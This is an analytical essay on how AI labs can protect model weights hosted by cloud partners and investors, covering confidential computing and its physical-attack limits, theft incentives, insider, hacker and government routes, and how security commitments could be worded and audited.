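
Confidential computing closes off part of the machine from its owner. The closed part is called a trusted execution environment, or *enclave*. Even the machine's own operating system cannot read an enclave's memory, and the hardware switches off the debugging tools that engineers normally use to look inside a running program. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, a lab would use it like this:

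1. The lab encrypts the weights and gives the provider the encrypted file.
2. The provider starts an enclave running a program that both companies have inspected.
3. The hardware measures the program and signs a statement of exactly what is running.
4. A separate key service checks the statement and releases the decryption key only if the program is the approved one.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and runs the model, and only the answers come out.

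If all this works, a technician with an administrator's password finds only encrypted data, and so does a hacker who has taken over the rest of the machine. The design applies the capability view to a single computer by assuming that the attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the provider's network and storage, and that no company involved trusts any other. It also lets a provider truthfully tell customers that it cannot read their secrets.

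Amazon's Nitro system shows how far a provider can go. Amazon's terms of service guarantee that its staff have no access to customer data on it, and Amazon had the security firm NCC Group examine that claim. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention the outside review because customers find it difficult to check such claims themselves.

### Where the protection stops

Confidential computing is weakest against someone with physical access to the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list physical attacks among the technology's inherent risks, some of which may fall outside its security guarantees. They quote the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that says it aims to ensure that breaking into an enclave "is not an economically or logically viable attack". Whether an attack is economically viable depends on what the attacker stands to gain, and a leading model is worth far more than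 most of what companies keep in the cloud.

In October 2025, academics published TEE.fail, an attack that defeated enclaves built on recent Intel and AMD processors and undermined Nvidia's version for AI chips. It required physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment. Intel and AMD responded that physical attacks were outside the scope of their protections. A data centre's owner has physical access to the servers, so a lab that needs protection from the owner needs more than this hardware currently offers. RAND seems to have anticipated the problem, since its conditions for using confidential computing at SL4 include defences against physical attack.

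Where the decryption key is kept matters just as much. Storing it in the provider's own key service is most convenient, but then the provider "essentially has access to it", as Pattern Labs and Anthropic put it, and could bypass the rules on who may use it. The lab can instead keep the key on its own machine, but it then has to build a secure key service and connect it to the provider over an outside network. Or the lab can generate the key inside the enclave and keep it there. RAND in effect requires this at SL4 and SL5, although it is hard to do with some existing enclaves. Thieves who expect to get the key later also have a reason to steal the encrypted file now.

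A lab that relies on a signed statement about what is running also has to trust whoever made the hardware. If the signing key leaks, or the hardware measures the program wrongly, an attacker can pass off a malicious program as the approved one. Amazon designs the Nitro system, so a lab that relies on it for protection against Amazon has to trust evidence produced by Amazon's own system. An outside audit helps, but the auditors examine the design and some of the equipment, not every server Amazon later installs.

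Models run mostly on specialised AI chips, and only some of these, such as Nvidia's H100, have confidential computing built in. An engineer can attach other chips to an enclave on the main processor, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this arrangement "is not airtight". Google's own AI chips did not yet support confidential computing when elsiejang1 surveyed the field in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. The same newsletter points out that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre used to run them. Large models also run across many chips at once, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the connections between chips out of their analysis, along with training and backup copies.

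Engineers can make mistakes even with good hardware. WhatsApp uses confidential computing to run AI features on messages without letting its owner, Meta, read them. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, zabuqasem reports that the security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems in the system, eight of them serious. Engineers can usually fix such flaws once an auditor finds them, which is a good reason to pay for audits, but fixing the software doesn't change who owns the building where the hardware runs.

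Outsiders can't tell how much of this protection Claude has. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on a similar system, describes Anthropic's paper as a high-level overview with no implementation that others could deploy. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on LessWrong, estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch enclave-based services by mid-2027, which suggests its author did not think they already had. Anthropic may have protections it has not described.

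One participant in the 2025 dispute argued that cloud companies presumably know how to stop disloyal staff, because they also run computers for the US government at the Top Secret level. Habryka replied that Claude runs in ordinary data centres. A provider's experience with secret systems is evidence that it can control a lone technician, if it applies the same care elsewhere. But that experience gives the lab no assurance against an order from the provider's leadership, because the people who would enforce the controls work for the company that gave the order.

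### What investors can reach

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. FTC staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), using documents up to September 2024. They blacked out many names, so a reader often learns only that "at least one" partnership contained a certain term. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

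The rights they found differ greatly in how close they bring a partner to the weights:

| What the partner has | What it provides | Does it reach the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Shares without votes | Part of any rise in the lab's value | No |
| A seat on the board, or as an observer | Plans, budgets and advance word of big decisions | No |
| Information rights | Revenue, customer numbers, computing needs | No |
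| A licence to the lab's technology | Models, methods or code, depending on the contract | Sometimes, and lawfully |
| Engineers working inside the lab | Know-how | Depends on their assignment |
| The data centre | Buildings, machines, networks and logs | Yes, unless the hardware prevents it |

A large shareholding can give an investor little control over a company. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. The filing projects that Amazon will own 14.7 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.7 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Their shares will generally carry no votes, and a company belonging to Anthropic's founders holds 50.1 per cent of the voting power. Amazon and Google will therefore be unable to replace Anthropic's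 directors or order it to do anything, even though they will together own more than a quarter of the company.

Anthropic seems to have considered rivals' voting power. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports, based on the contracts attached to the filing, that employees receive a class of voting stock that they lose if they go to work for a competitor. Google, one such competitor, holds Anthropic shares that generally carry no votes. These rules protect Anthropic's decisions from competitors, but they don't protect the copies of its models in Google's buildings.

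A board seat is more useful to a partner than shares alone, mainly because it gives the partner information and influence. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Directors discuss strategy, approve budgets and oversee legal compliance. They don't need a copy of the model for any of this, and a director who asked for one would attract attention.

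Information rights can be valuable to a competitor. At least one cloud company could see its partner lab's customer numbers and weekly revenue. With figures like these, it could work out which of the lab's products to imitate or what a stolen model would be worth, but it would still need another way to get the weights.

Licences and shared engineers matter more. The FTC counts models, training methods and source code as a lab's core technologies, and reports that "multiple" partnerships gave the cloud company access to some of them. FTC staff studied only three partnerships, two of them Anthropic's, so at least one of Anthropic's partners must have had such access, though not necessarily to weights. Microsoft's rights were probably the broadest. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation".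 One company described engineers working inside its partner's teams as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. At least one cloud company could see its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them, a permitted form of distillation.

A lab that gives a partner a copy of its model under licence has not broken a promise to prevent theft, because nothing was stolen. But anyone who wants the weights can now try to steal them from the partner, so the weights are no more secure than the partner's copy.

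### Investor, supplier and competitor at once

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each back Anthropic (Fortune, 2026), rent out computers that run Claude, and build their own AI models. Google is the clearest case of this overlap because its Gemini models compete directly with Claude. Broadcom also finances Anthropic and supplies it with chips, but it would have less use for Claude's weights because it doesn't make leading AI models.

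The combination of roles worried people inside these companies. One cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" to use until its own model could compete. According to the FTC, another document discusses the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research. These remarks are evidence that cloud companies want what the labs know, but they do not show that anyone considered stealing it. A company that can lawfully learn from its partner also has less reason to steal from it.

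A supplier can also put pressure on a lab. RAND groups "organizational leverage attacks" with bribes and extortion in its list of ways to get at model weights. Anthropic's suppliers have plenty of leverage. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Google can make $30 billion of funding conditional on Anthropic's revenue. Broadcom will accept notes instead of cash for up to $42 billion of rent on its chips, with interest at 9 per cent a year, or 13 per cent during a breach of the agreement.

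There is no public evidence that any of these companies has used its position to ask for weights, and an open demand would warn the lab about what the supplier wanted. But a request for more access might look innocent. Anthropic works closely with Amazon's engineers on the design of future AI chips, and the engineers would do this better if they knew more about the models the chips will run. A lab has to decide how much to share without being able to tell whether an engineer is just curious or is carrying out a company's plan.

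The lab also has some leverage because it is a very large customer. But one cloud company told its executives that it risked little by building data centres for its partner, since it could rent the machines to others or use them itself if the partner ran out of money.

RAND's experts largely agreed about digital break-ins, but their opinions on attacks through physical access, suppliers and people varied widely. A lab that uses RAND's levels to judge its cloud provider is therefore relying on the part of the assessment on which the experts agreed least.

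### What a theft would be worth

On Twitter, Habryka sketched the financial case for stealing model weights. Suppose 30 per cent of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best AI model, and stealing Anthropic's weights would make Microsoft 10 percentage points more likely to have it. The expected gain is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 per cent of the company's value, which is $90 billion if Microsoft is worth $3 trillion.

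As with a contract penalty, a company that cared only about money would weigh this gain against the cost of discovery multiplied by its chance. With a gain of 3 per cent, the theft breaks even at these points:

| Chance of discovery | Cost of discovery at which theft breaks even |
|---|---|
| 5% | 60% of the company's value |
| 10% | 30% |
| 25% | 12% |
| 50% | 6% |

Habryka supposed that Microsoft put the chance of discovery below 10 per cent. Theft would then pay unless getting caught destroyed at least 30 per cent of the company's value. This assumes that the company keeps its gains even if caught. If a court could take away all the gains, the break-even loss would be 27 per cent of the company's value at a 10 per cent chance of discovery, and 3 per cent at a 50 per cent chance.

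Max Hodak, who runs a brain-implant company, objected that the damage to Microsoft's market value would far exceed any gain from the theft, and that executives would not treat the question as a calculation. He said the theft would almost certainly be a felony, executives would go to prison, prosecutors would probably charge the company too, and Microsoft would suffer permanent damage. He thought there was about zero chance that Microsoft had a team for spying on its own American customers.

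Hodak is right that prison changes the calculation, because executives would serve the sentence while shareholders would get most of the gain. Fines are a weaker deterrent. Under US law, the largest fine for a company that steals a trade secret is $5 million or three times what the secret was worth to it, whichever is greater. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, the expected fine for stealing a very valuable secret is at most 30 per cent of its value, so a company worried only about the fine would still steal it.

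Habryka answered that executives do commit felonies under enough pressure, and thought Volkswagen had much less to gain from its emissions fraud than Microsoft would from a theft. Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value in two trading days after the fraud became public in September 2015, and some of the people responsible went to prison. A third is slightly more than the 30 per cent in Habryka's example, so even a loss that large would make the theft only roughly a fair bet.

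The comparison is inexact because Volkswagen had deceived millions of customers and many governments, whereas a stolen model would have one main victim. But cloud companies depend on their customers' trust. Banks, hospitals and governments keep secrets in Microsoft's data centres, and some would leave if they learned that it had stolen from a customer. The Volkswagen case is more useful as evidence about motives. The people who cheated had targets they could not meet honestly at an acceptable price, and few of them stood to gain much personally. A lab should therefore worry more about a provider whose own models are falling behind than about one that is merely large and rich.

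Habryka's figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If only 10 per cent of the company's value comes from having the best model, and a theft makes this 3 points likelier, the expected gain is 0.3 per cent of the company's value. With a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the theft then loses money on average if discovery would cost the company more than 3 per cent of its value. Habryka's 10-point figure is the most doubtful, because a partner may already learn much from the lab's outputs and engineers, which would leave less to gain from a theft. The partner also couldn't sell Claude under its own name, so it would have to use the weights to improve its own model.

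Owning part of the lab makes little difference on these numbers. At the $965 billion valuation Fortune reported in June 2026, a 14.7 per cent stake in Anthropic is worth about $142 billion. A theft would have to destroy 63 per cent of Anthropic's value to cost Amazon the $90 billion in the example. Anthropic would still have its model after a theft, so a loss that large would be unlikely unless customers left.

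Habryka did not think the bet was good in November 2025 but thought it could become attractive within months. That was reasonable, because the gain grows with the share of a company's value that depends on AI, while the prison sentence stays the same. A lab that judges its partners by their incentives would have to repeat the calculation whenever the market changed, using figures that only the partner knows.

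### Four ways to lose weights through a partner

A partner's good faith rules out only a decision by the company itself to steal a lab's weights. The lab can still lose them through the partner if an employee steals them, a hacker takes over the partner's access, or a government forces the partner to hand them over.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the yearly chance of losing the weights is 0.1 per cent through a decision by the company, 1 per cent through an employee, 2 per cent through a hacker and 0.5 per cent through a government. If the four are independent, the total chance is about 3.6 per cent. If the lab somehow proved that the company would never steal the weights, the total would fall only to about 3.5 per cent. With Habryka's 6 per cent for the company's decision, the same proof would matter a great deal. The value of knowing a partner's intentions therefore depends on how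 much of the danger comes from them.

**An employee steals.** In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) gave the example of an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design, even though Google is widely regarded as one of the best-protected companies in the industry. When a provider's employee steals from a lab, both companies want to prevent the theft, so the lab can expect the provider's help. The provider can vet its staff, require two people to approve sensitive actions and check its logs honestly. Confidential computing also works best in this case, because one employee rarely has the time, equipment and privacy to attack the hardware.

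**A hacker takes over the partner's access.** In 2023 a hacking group linked to China obtained a digital key that Microsoft used to sign login credentials. The group used it to forge credentials and read the email of more than 500 people, including the US Secretary of Commerce, at 22 organisations. The State Department detected the intrusion, which Microsoft had missed, using detailed logs for which the department had paid extra.

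The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that examined major hacks, reported in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the breach. It blamed a series of avoidable errors and a corporate culture that gave security too little priority, and found that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. Nobody suggested that Microsoft wanted its customers' email stolen, but its good intentions made no difference to what the hackers could read.

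The case shows why it matters where a decryption key is kept, although the hackers took email rather than weights, and a cloud company may guard its AI servers more carefully than its mail system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a lab keeps its key with the cloud company, an attacker who compromises that company may be able to decrypt the model. This would be much harder if the lab held the key itself and released it only to an approved enclave. The State Department's experience also suggests that a lab should insist on detailed logs, because the customer may notice an intrusion before the provider does.

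**A government compels the partner.** Even an honest, well-run provider can be subject to a court order, perhaps one that forbids it to tell the lab. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that a subpoena cannot make a company hand over user messages it cannot read. The same reasoning applies to weights that only an enclave can decrypt.

A government might then order the provider to break its own protections. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone, so no higher court decided whether the government could force a company to do this. A government could more easily use a data centre's owner than the FBI could use Apple, because the owner has the hardware in its own building.

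American cloud companies also run data centres in many other countries, each with its own courts and intelligence services. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect from a state when they are stored in its territory, and this applies wherever the lab's cloud provider keeps a copy. A lab can reduce this danger by choosing which countries may host its best models, whether or not it trusts the provider.

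## Which wording can be kept and checked?

A lab can lose its weights through a partner that meant no harm, so readers of a security commitment need to know which losses the lab has promised to prevent. Most current commitments leave this unclear. Companies tend to list the protections they use, or promise to keep out "adversaries" without saying how capable those adversaries are or whether they could include the data centre's owner.

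### How companies name attackers

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the AI-testing non-profit METR, compares the safety policies of twelve AI companies as of that December. METR found that all but the South Korean company Naver had committed to protecting model weights, but they differed widely in whom they promised to stop. Microsoft aimed its protections for high-risk models at "most cybercrime groups and insider threats". Meta named no adversary but promised to prevent theft of its most dangerous models as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". In their 2025 policies, xAI described a motivated thief who does not work for a state, and Amazon referred simply to a malicious actor.

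Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies most on capability, because it uses RAND's security levels. For models that could greatly help people make weapons of mass destruction, launch cyberattacks or manipulate the public, the company recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. The previous version recommended SL2. The company recommends SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could fully automate it.

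Google DeepMind chooses these levels partly by asking who would benefit from a theft. A model that helps make weapons would most benefit people with few resources, and Google DeepMind thinks such people are unlikely to be able to mount an OC3 operation, so it settles for level 2+. This is a version of the combined view, but it overlooks that a more capable thief could steal the model and sell it to those people.

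OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, describes the company's security practices as "designed to protect against external and internal adversaries", which covers all adversaries without specifying any. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May to explain how it complies with new laws, is clearer about insiders. It counts employees and contractors as insiders, but a cloud company's technician is not an OpenAI employee, and few readers would call that person an OpenAI contractor. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* asked the company to discuss which actors it planned to withstand and which it did not.

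The rules leave companies plenty of room in how they describe attackers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased weights against "internal or external parties". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes a little further. Signatories must set a "security goal" that specifies the actors they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, but they can choose how to describe those actors. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and says it covers how the company protects model weights. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

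In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues define outside attackers by capability but sort staff into five "sensitivity levels" according to what each person can reach. Anyone who enters the most secure rooms without an escort needs the highest level of vetting and a second vetted person beside them. This rule depends on where people go, so it would also apply to technicians employed by a data-centre operator.

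| Document | Attackers | Basis | Is the data centre's owner in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | External and internal adversaries | Position inside or outside | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Employees and contractors; no outsiders named | Access | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Operations at RAND's levels, insiders, well-resourced non-state groups | Capability and access | Not stated |
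| Microsoft, 2025 | Most cybercrime groups, insiders | Motive and access | Not stated |
| Meta, 2025 | None named | None | Not stated |
| Amazon, 2025 | A malicious actor | Intent | Not stated |
| xAI, 2025 | A motivated non-state actor | Intent and sponsor | Not stated |
| SB 53 | Internal or external parties | Position inside or outside | Not stated |
| EU Code of Practice | Those the company names, including insiders and non-state outsiders | The company's choice | The company's choice |
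| SL5 draft | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | Capability, and access for staff | Its staff are, if they enter secure rooms |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft own the data centres where they run most of their models, so they have less need to mention a separate hosting company. But their policies cover their own models and not the copies of Claude they host. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require companies that host AI models, as well as those that develop them, to secure the systems they control. This would narrow the gap by giving the hosting company its own legal duty to keep out hackers, whatever the lab had promised.

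### Promises that are hard to break

Some companies have worded their commitments so that an auditor could hardly ever find a breach. Google DeepMind will accept the risk of a dangerous model if the model's security reaches the recommended level, or if the company judges that "the level of security applied is adequate". One reason it gives for judging security adequate is that the model is at least as well protected as similar models elsewhere. If every competitor protected its models badly, Google DeepMind could do the same and still meet its commitment.

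This is reasonable in one respect, because if criminals can steal an equally dangerous model from a careless competitor, guarding Google's copy does less to prevent a catastrophe. But that argument concerns misuse, and it does little to help a reader judge whether anyone can steal Google's weights. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the higher security level but criticises the company for relying on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. Meta's phrase "commercially practicable" creates a similar problem, because the promise may no longer cover a protection once it becomes too expensive.

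In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected, but did not promise, to update its framework before any of its models reached "Critical", its highest level of danger. On 18 August 2026 Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or reaching that level. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that a model called Astra had reached Critical for cyberattacks. OpenAI set out to cover two dangers, people who might misuse Astra and unauthorised actions by the model itself, and described safeguards against both. Theft of the model's weights was not one of the two.

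A reader of these documents cannot tell which thieves Astra's weights are safe from, and nobody can hold a company to an expectation. OpenAI may still guard the weights well. It paused some training for two weeks to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its systems, which probably helps against thieves too.

### What an auditor could test

Mitch and colleagues found that systems for enforcing security standards work less well when any of four elements is weak: the institution in charge, the requirements, the checks on compliance, or the penalties. The wording of a commitment sets the requirements, and an auditor can only check a company against what it has committed to do.

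A list of controls is the easiest thing to audit. OpenAI says it encrypts weights "at rest and in transit" (in storage and while they are being sent), has several people approve access to them and keeps detailed logs. It also undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an accounting firm examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. But a company can pass every check and still be unable to stop a particular thief. For example, an auditor could confirm both kinds of encryption, and the owner of an ordinary server could still read the weights from its memory while the model was running.

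Auditors also usually look at samples. Anthropic's 2025 policy, as METR quotes it, called for a "sampling-based audit" of whether its controls were working. Sampling is a good way to find frequent violations but a poor way to find a single theft. If one in 20 log entries breaks the rules, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one violation. If only one entry in 10,000 records someone copying the weights, a sample of the same size has a 0.6 per cent chance of including it.

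The natural way to check a commitment based on adversaries' capabilities is to simulate an attack. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Cathedral, an outside security firm, would use OpenAI's own models to challenge OpenAI's defences. Such an exercise can show OpenAI where it is weak, and outsiders could learn from it too if OpenAI published how many people took part, how long they had, what access they started with and how far they got. Microsoft promised that its testers would "reasonably simulate relevant threat actors", so an auditor would have to ask which actors count as relevant. An auditor could check a promise to stop ten professionals with $1 million by hiring ten professionals and giving them that budget.

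If a commitment depends on what a partner wants, an auditor can check whether the lab was careful in judging the partner's intent, but not whether its judgment was right. Accountants do something similar with bad debts when they examine whether a company's estimate was reasonable, without knowing which customers will fail to pay. A lab's auditor could ask whether the lab wrote down its reasons for trusting each partner, whether it reassessed a partner that launched a competing model, and whether anyone ignored a warning.

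**Access.** The auditor would list everyone who can enter the room, service the machines, use the provider's administrative tools or obtain the decryption key, and compare this with the lab's own list of people with access. Anyone missing from the lab's list would be a finding. The auditor would have to repeat the work because the list would soon go out of date as people changed jobs. Another difficulty is that most of the records belong to the provider.

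Any auditor therefore needs the provider's cooperation. An auditor hired by Anthropic could examine Anthropic's offices, but could inspect a data centre owned by Amazon only if Anthropic's contract with Amazon gave it that right or Amazon agreed.

The auditor should also be independent of the site, but Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard lets an organisation's own chief security officer or site security manager approve its secure rooms. If the data-centre operator employed the site security manager, the operator would be approving its own rooms.

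Mitch and colleagues describe several arrangements with more independence. In one, an industry body would certify labs after an outside audit, list them in a public register and disclose when one fell short. In another, labs would need government authorisation to sell to federal agencies, and periodic audits to keep it. Both are voluntary, and neither includes the break-in tests by government teams that the legally required version would have. Of the available checks, those tests most closely match a promise to withstand a capable state.

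### One promise, three wordings

No company has published the promises below. The wordings, and the judgements about how each would fare, are original analysis.

Imagine a lab that runs its models in data centres belonging to Company X. It could promise one of the following:

- *By capability:* "We will prevent any team of up to ten professionals, with up to $1 million and several months, from copying our model weights without our permission. This applies whoever they work for and whatever access they already have."
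- *By intent:* "We will prevent anyone we have good reason to think wants to steal our model weights from copying them. This includes criminals, hostile governments and our competitors."
- *By access:* "We will prevent anyone with access to our model weights, or to the machines that run them, from copying them without our permission, whether that access came from a job, a contract or a break-in. Exception: we do not promise to stop Company X if its senior management orders a copy or a government compels it to make one."

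Suppose five things happen. In four of them, somebody obtains a usable copy of the weights. In the fifth, which involves the investor, nobody has copied anything yet.

| Event | By capability | By intent | By access, with exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executive at Company X orders a theft | Broken | Kept, unless the lab had good reason to suspect Company X | Kept, because of the exception |
| A criminal bribes a technician at Company X | Broken | Broken | Broken |
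| A hacker enters through Company X | Broken if the team was within the limits | Broken if the lab had reason to expect the hacker | Broken |
| An investor becomes a rival | No change | The investor comes into scope | No change |
| A government makes Company X hand over a copy | Broken if a small team could make the copy | Depends on whether the government counts as hostile | Kept, because of the exception |

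In the executive's case, a few engineers would know about the theft, and their employer would own the logs. The lab might find out only if one of the engineers talked, or if Company X's next model looked suspiciously like the lab's.

With the capability wording, however, the lab has already failed if a team of ten with control of the building could copy the weights. An auditor could discover this before any theft by giving testers a similar machine. To keep the promise, the lab would need either its own data centres or chips that resist attacks by their owner, with a decryption key outside Company X's control. With the intent wording, the two sides would argue about what the lab knew. Only someone who could read the lab's internal assessments could say whether, for example, a year of Company X's own models falling behind was a good reason to suspect it. With the access wording, the lab has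 built no defence against this theft, but its customers knew that.

All three wordings cover a technician bribed by a criminal. Company X would probably notice the theft first and have good reason to investigate, but it might be slow to admit the theft to a large customer. The lab would have needed a contract requiring prompt notice, its own copy of the logs, two-person approval for sensitive work, and hardware that hides the weights from any employee acting alone.

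If the technician instead acted out of curiosity and nobody paid, the lab could claim to have kept its promise under the intent wording, because it had no reason to think the technician wanted the weights. The theft would still be a failure under the other two wordings.

**The hacker.** Either company or a third party might detect the break-in. It would be much harder to tell whether the lab had broken the capability promise, because that depends on whether the hackers were a team of ten or a hundred. Investigators often never find out, and a lab that had just lost its weights would want to believe it was a hundred. An auditor could decide more fairly by asking whether a team of ten could have used the same route. The intent wording covers hostile governments and criminals, so it plainly includes most hackers. In each case the lab would have needed to keep its key away from Company X and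 limit how much data could leave the building.

Suppose an investor whose engineers work inside the lab announces that it will build a competing model. Under the capability and access wordings, the lab has nothing new to do, because it already had to guard against those engineers. Under the intent wording, the commitment covers the investor as soon as the lab has good reason to regard it as a competitor, which may be months before the announcement.

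The announcement is public, but only the lab and its auditor can see whether the defences are ready. Suppose the defences take two years to build and the lab starts on the day of the announcement. It will break its promise if the investor's engineers could copy the weights during those two years. To avoid this, the lab would have needed to build the defences earlier, or to negotiate the right to send the engineers home and end the investor's access to the lab's plans. If the investor already holds a licensed copy, the lab can demand that the investor delete it but will struggle to confirm that no other copy exists.

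If a government ordered Company X to decrypt the weights, a court might forbid the company to tell the lab, and the lab could then break its promise without knowing. To prevent this, the lab would need to have set up a system beforehand in which Company X could not decrypt the weights even under orders, and a rule about which countries may host them.

The intent wording is least helpful here because the lab would have to say publicly which governments it considers friendly and which hostile. Most people wouldn't call it stealing if a friendly government gave the order, but they might if a hostile one did. Under the capability wording, the lab has failed if a few of Company X's engineers could make the copy, whichever government gave the order. All three wordings would need a sentence about lawful orders addressed to the lab itself, since no lab should promise to defy those.

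### Objections to each wording

The best objection to the capability wording is that a lab probably couldn't keep such a promise today. Current secure hardware does not reliably withstand someone with physical access, so a lab that used ordinary cloud data centres would probably break the promise as soon as it made it. The lab would then have to leave the cloud, fall behind its competitors or change the promise, and changing the promise is by far the easiest.

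Anthropic's record suggests that this worry is realistic. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its promise on insiders in a footnote. Its larger rewrite in February 2026 was public and came with reasons. According to GovAI, the main reason was a collective action problem in which less responsible companies could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down to put protections in place and others did not. The argument may be correct, but it applies to almost any promise that would slow a company down, and it becomes more persuasive as the expected delay grows.

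The law now makes it harder to rewrite a promise unnoticed. Anthropic argues that SB 53 ensures companies cannot quietly abandon their transparency commitments. OpenAI has committed to publishing material changes to its compliance framework, and the reasons for them, within 30 days. A company could still weaken a protection up to 30 days before explaining why. SB 53 also lets California fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework. The fine is small for these companies, but it gives their lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording in the compliance framework and leave strict promises in a voluntary policy.

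A lab would do better to state in advance when it may weaken a promise. OpenAI does this for one situation. If another company releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but only if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly and stays more protective than the other company. A lab could also promise 90 days' notice before weakening any security promise, and keep the old terms for models it had trained under them. If researchers suddenly found a flaw in its hardware, the lab could not give notice, but it could keep the promise in place and announce that it was failing to meet it.

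A lab could also give the capability promise a starting date. It might promise to withstand attacks by the owner of a data centre from 2029, and until then report each year on what it could withstand. Critics would reply that a distant date is easy to postpone, but yearly reports would at least let outsiders see whether the lab was getting closer.

The intent wording has a different weakness, because it rewards a lab for not investigating its partners. A lab that never investigates them will rarely have good reason to suspect one, so it can lose its weights and still claim that it kept its commitment. The commitment could treat the lab as knowing anything a careful lab would have discovered, and require regular reviews. But the warning signs will look clearer after a theft, and the lab and its critics will disagree about what a careful lab would have noticed. A lab would also be reluctant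 to record in an audited document that it suspected a company its business depended on.

Critics of the access wording can say that an exception leaves a threat uncovered even when the lab states it openly. If Company X hosts most of the lab's models, the lab's commitment excludes an order from the people with the most power over its weights. The lab could then add an exception for every partner that was expensive to guard against, and an auditor would report full compliance each time. Defenders can reply that customers, investors and regulators can at least see a named exception and object to it, which they could not do when Anthropic's promise depended on the meaning of "insider". A lab could make the exceptions harder to abuse by giving each one a reason and an expiry date.

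The access wording also has a problem that an exception for a partner can't fix. It promises to stop anyone who breaks in, including the world's best intelligence services, and no lab can currently do that. The lab would have to limit the promise to attackers up to a certain strength, such as RAND's OC3, and that part of the promise would then define attackers by capability.
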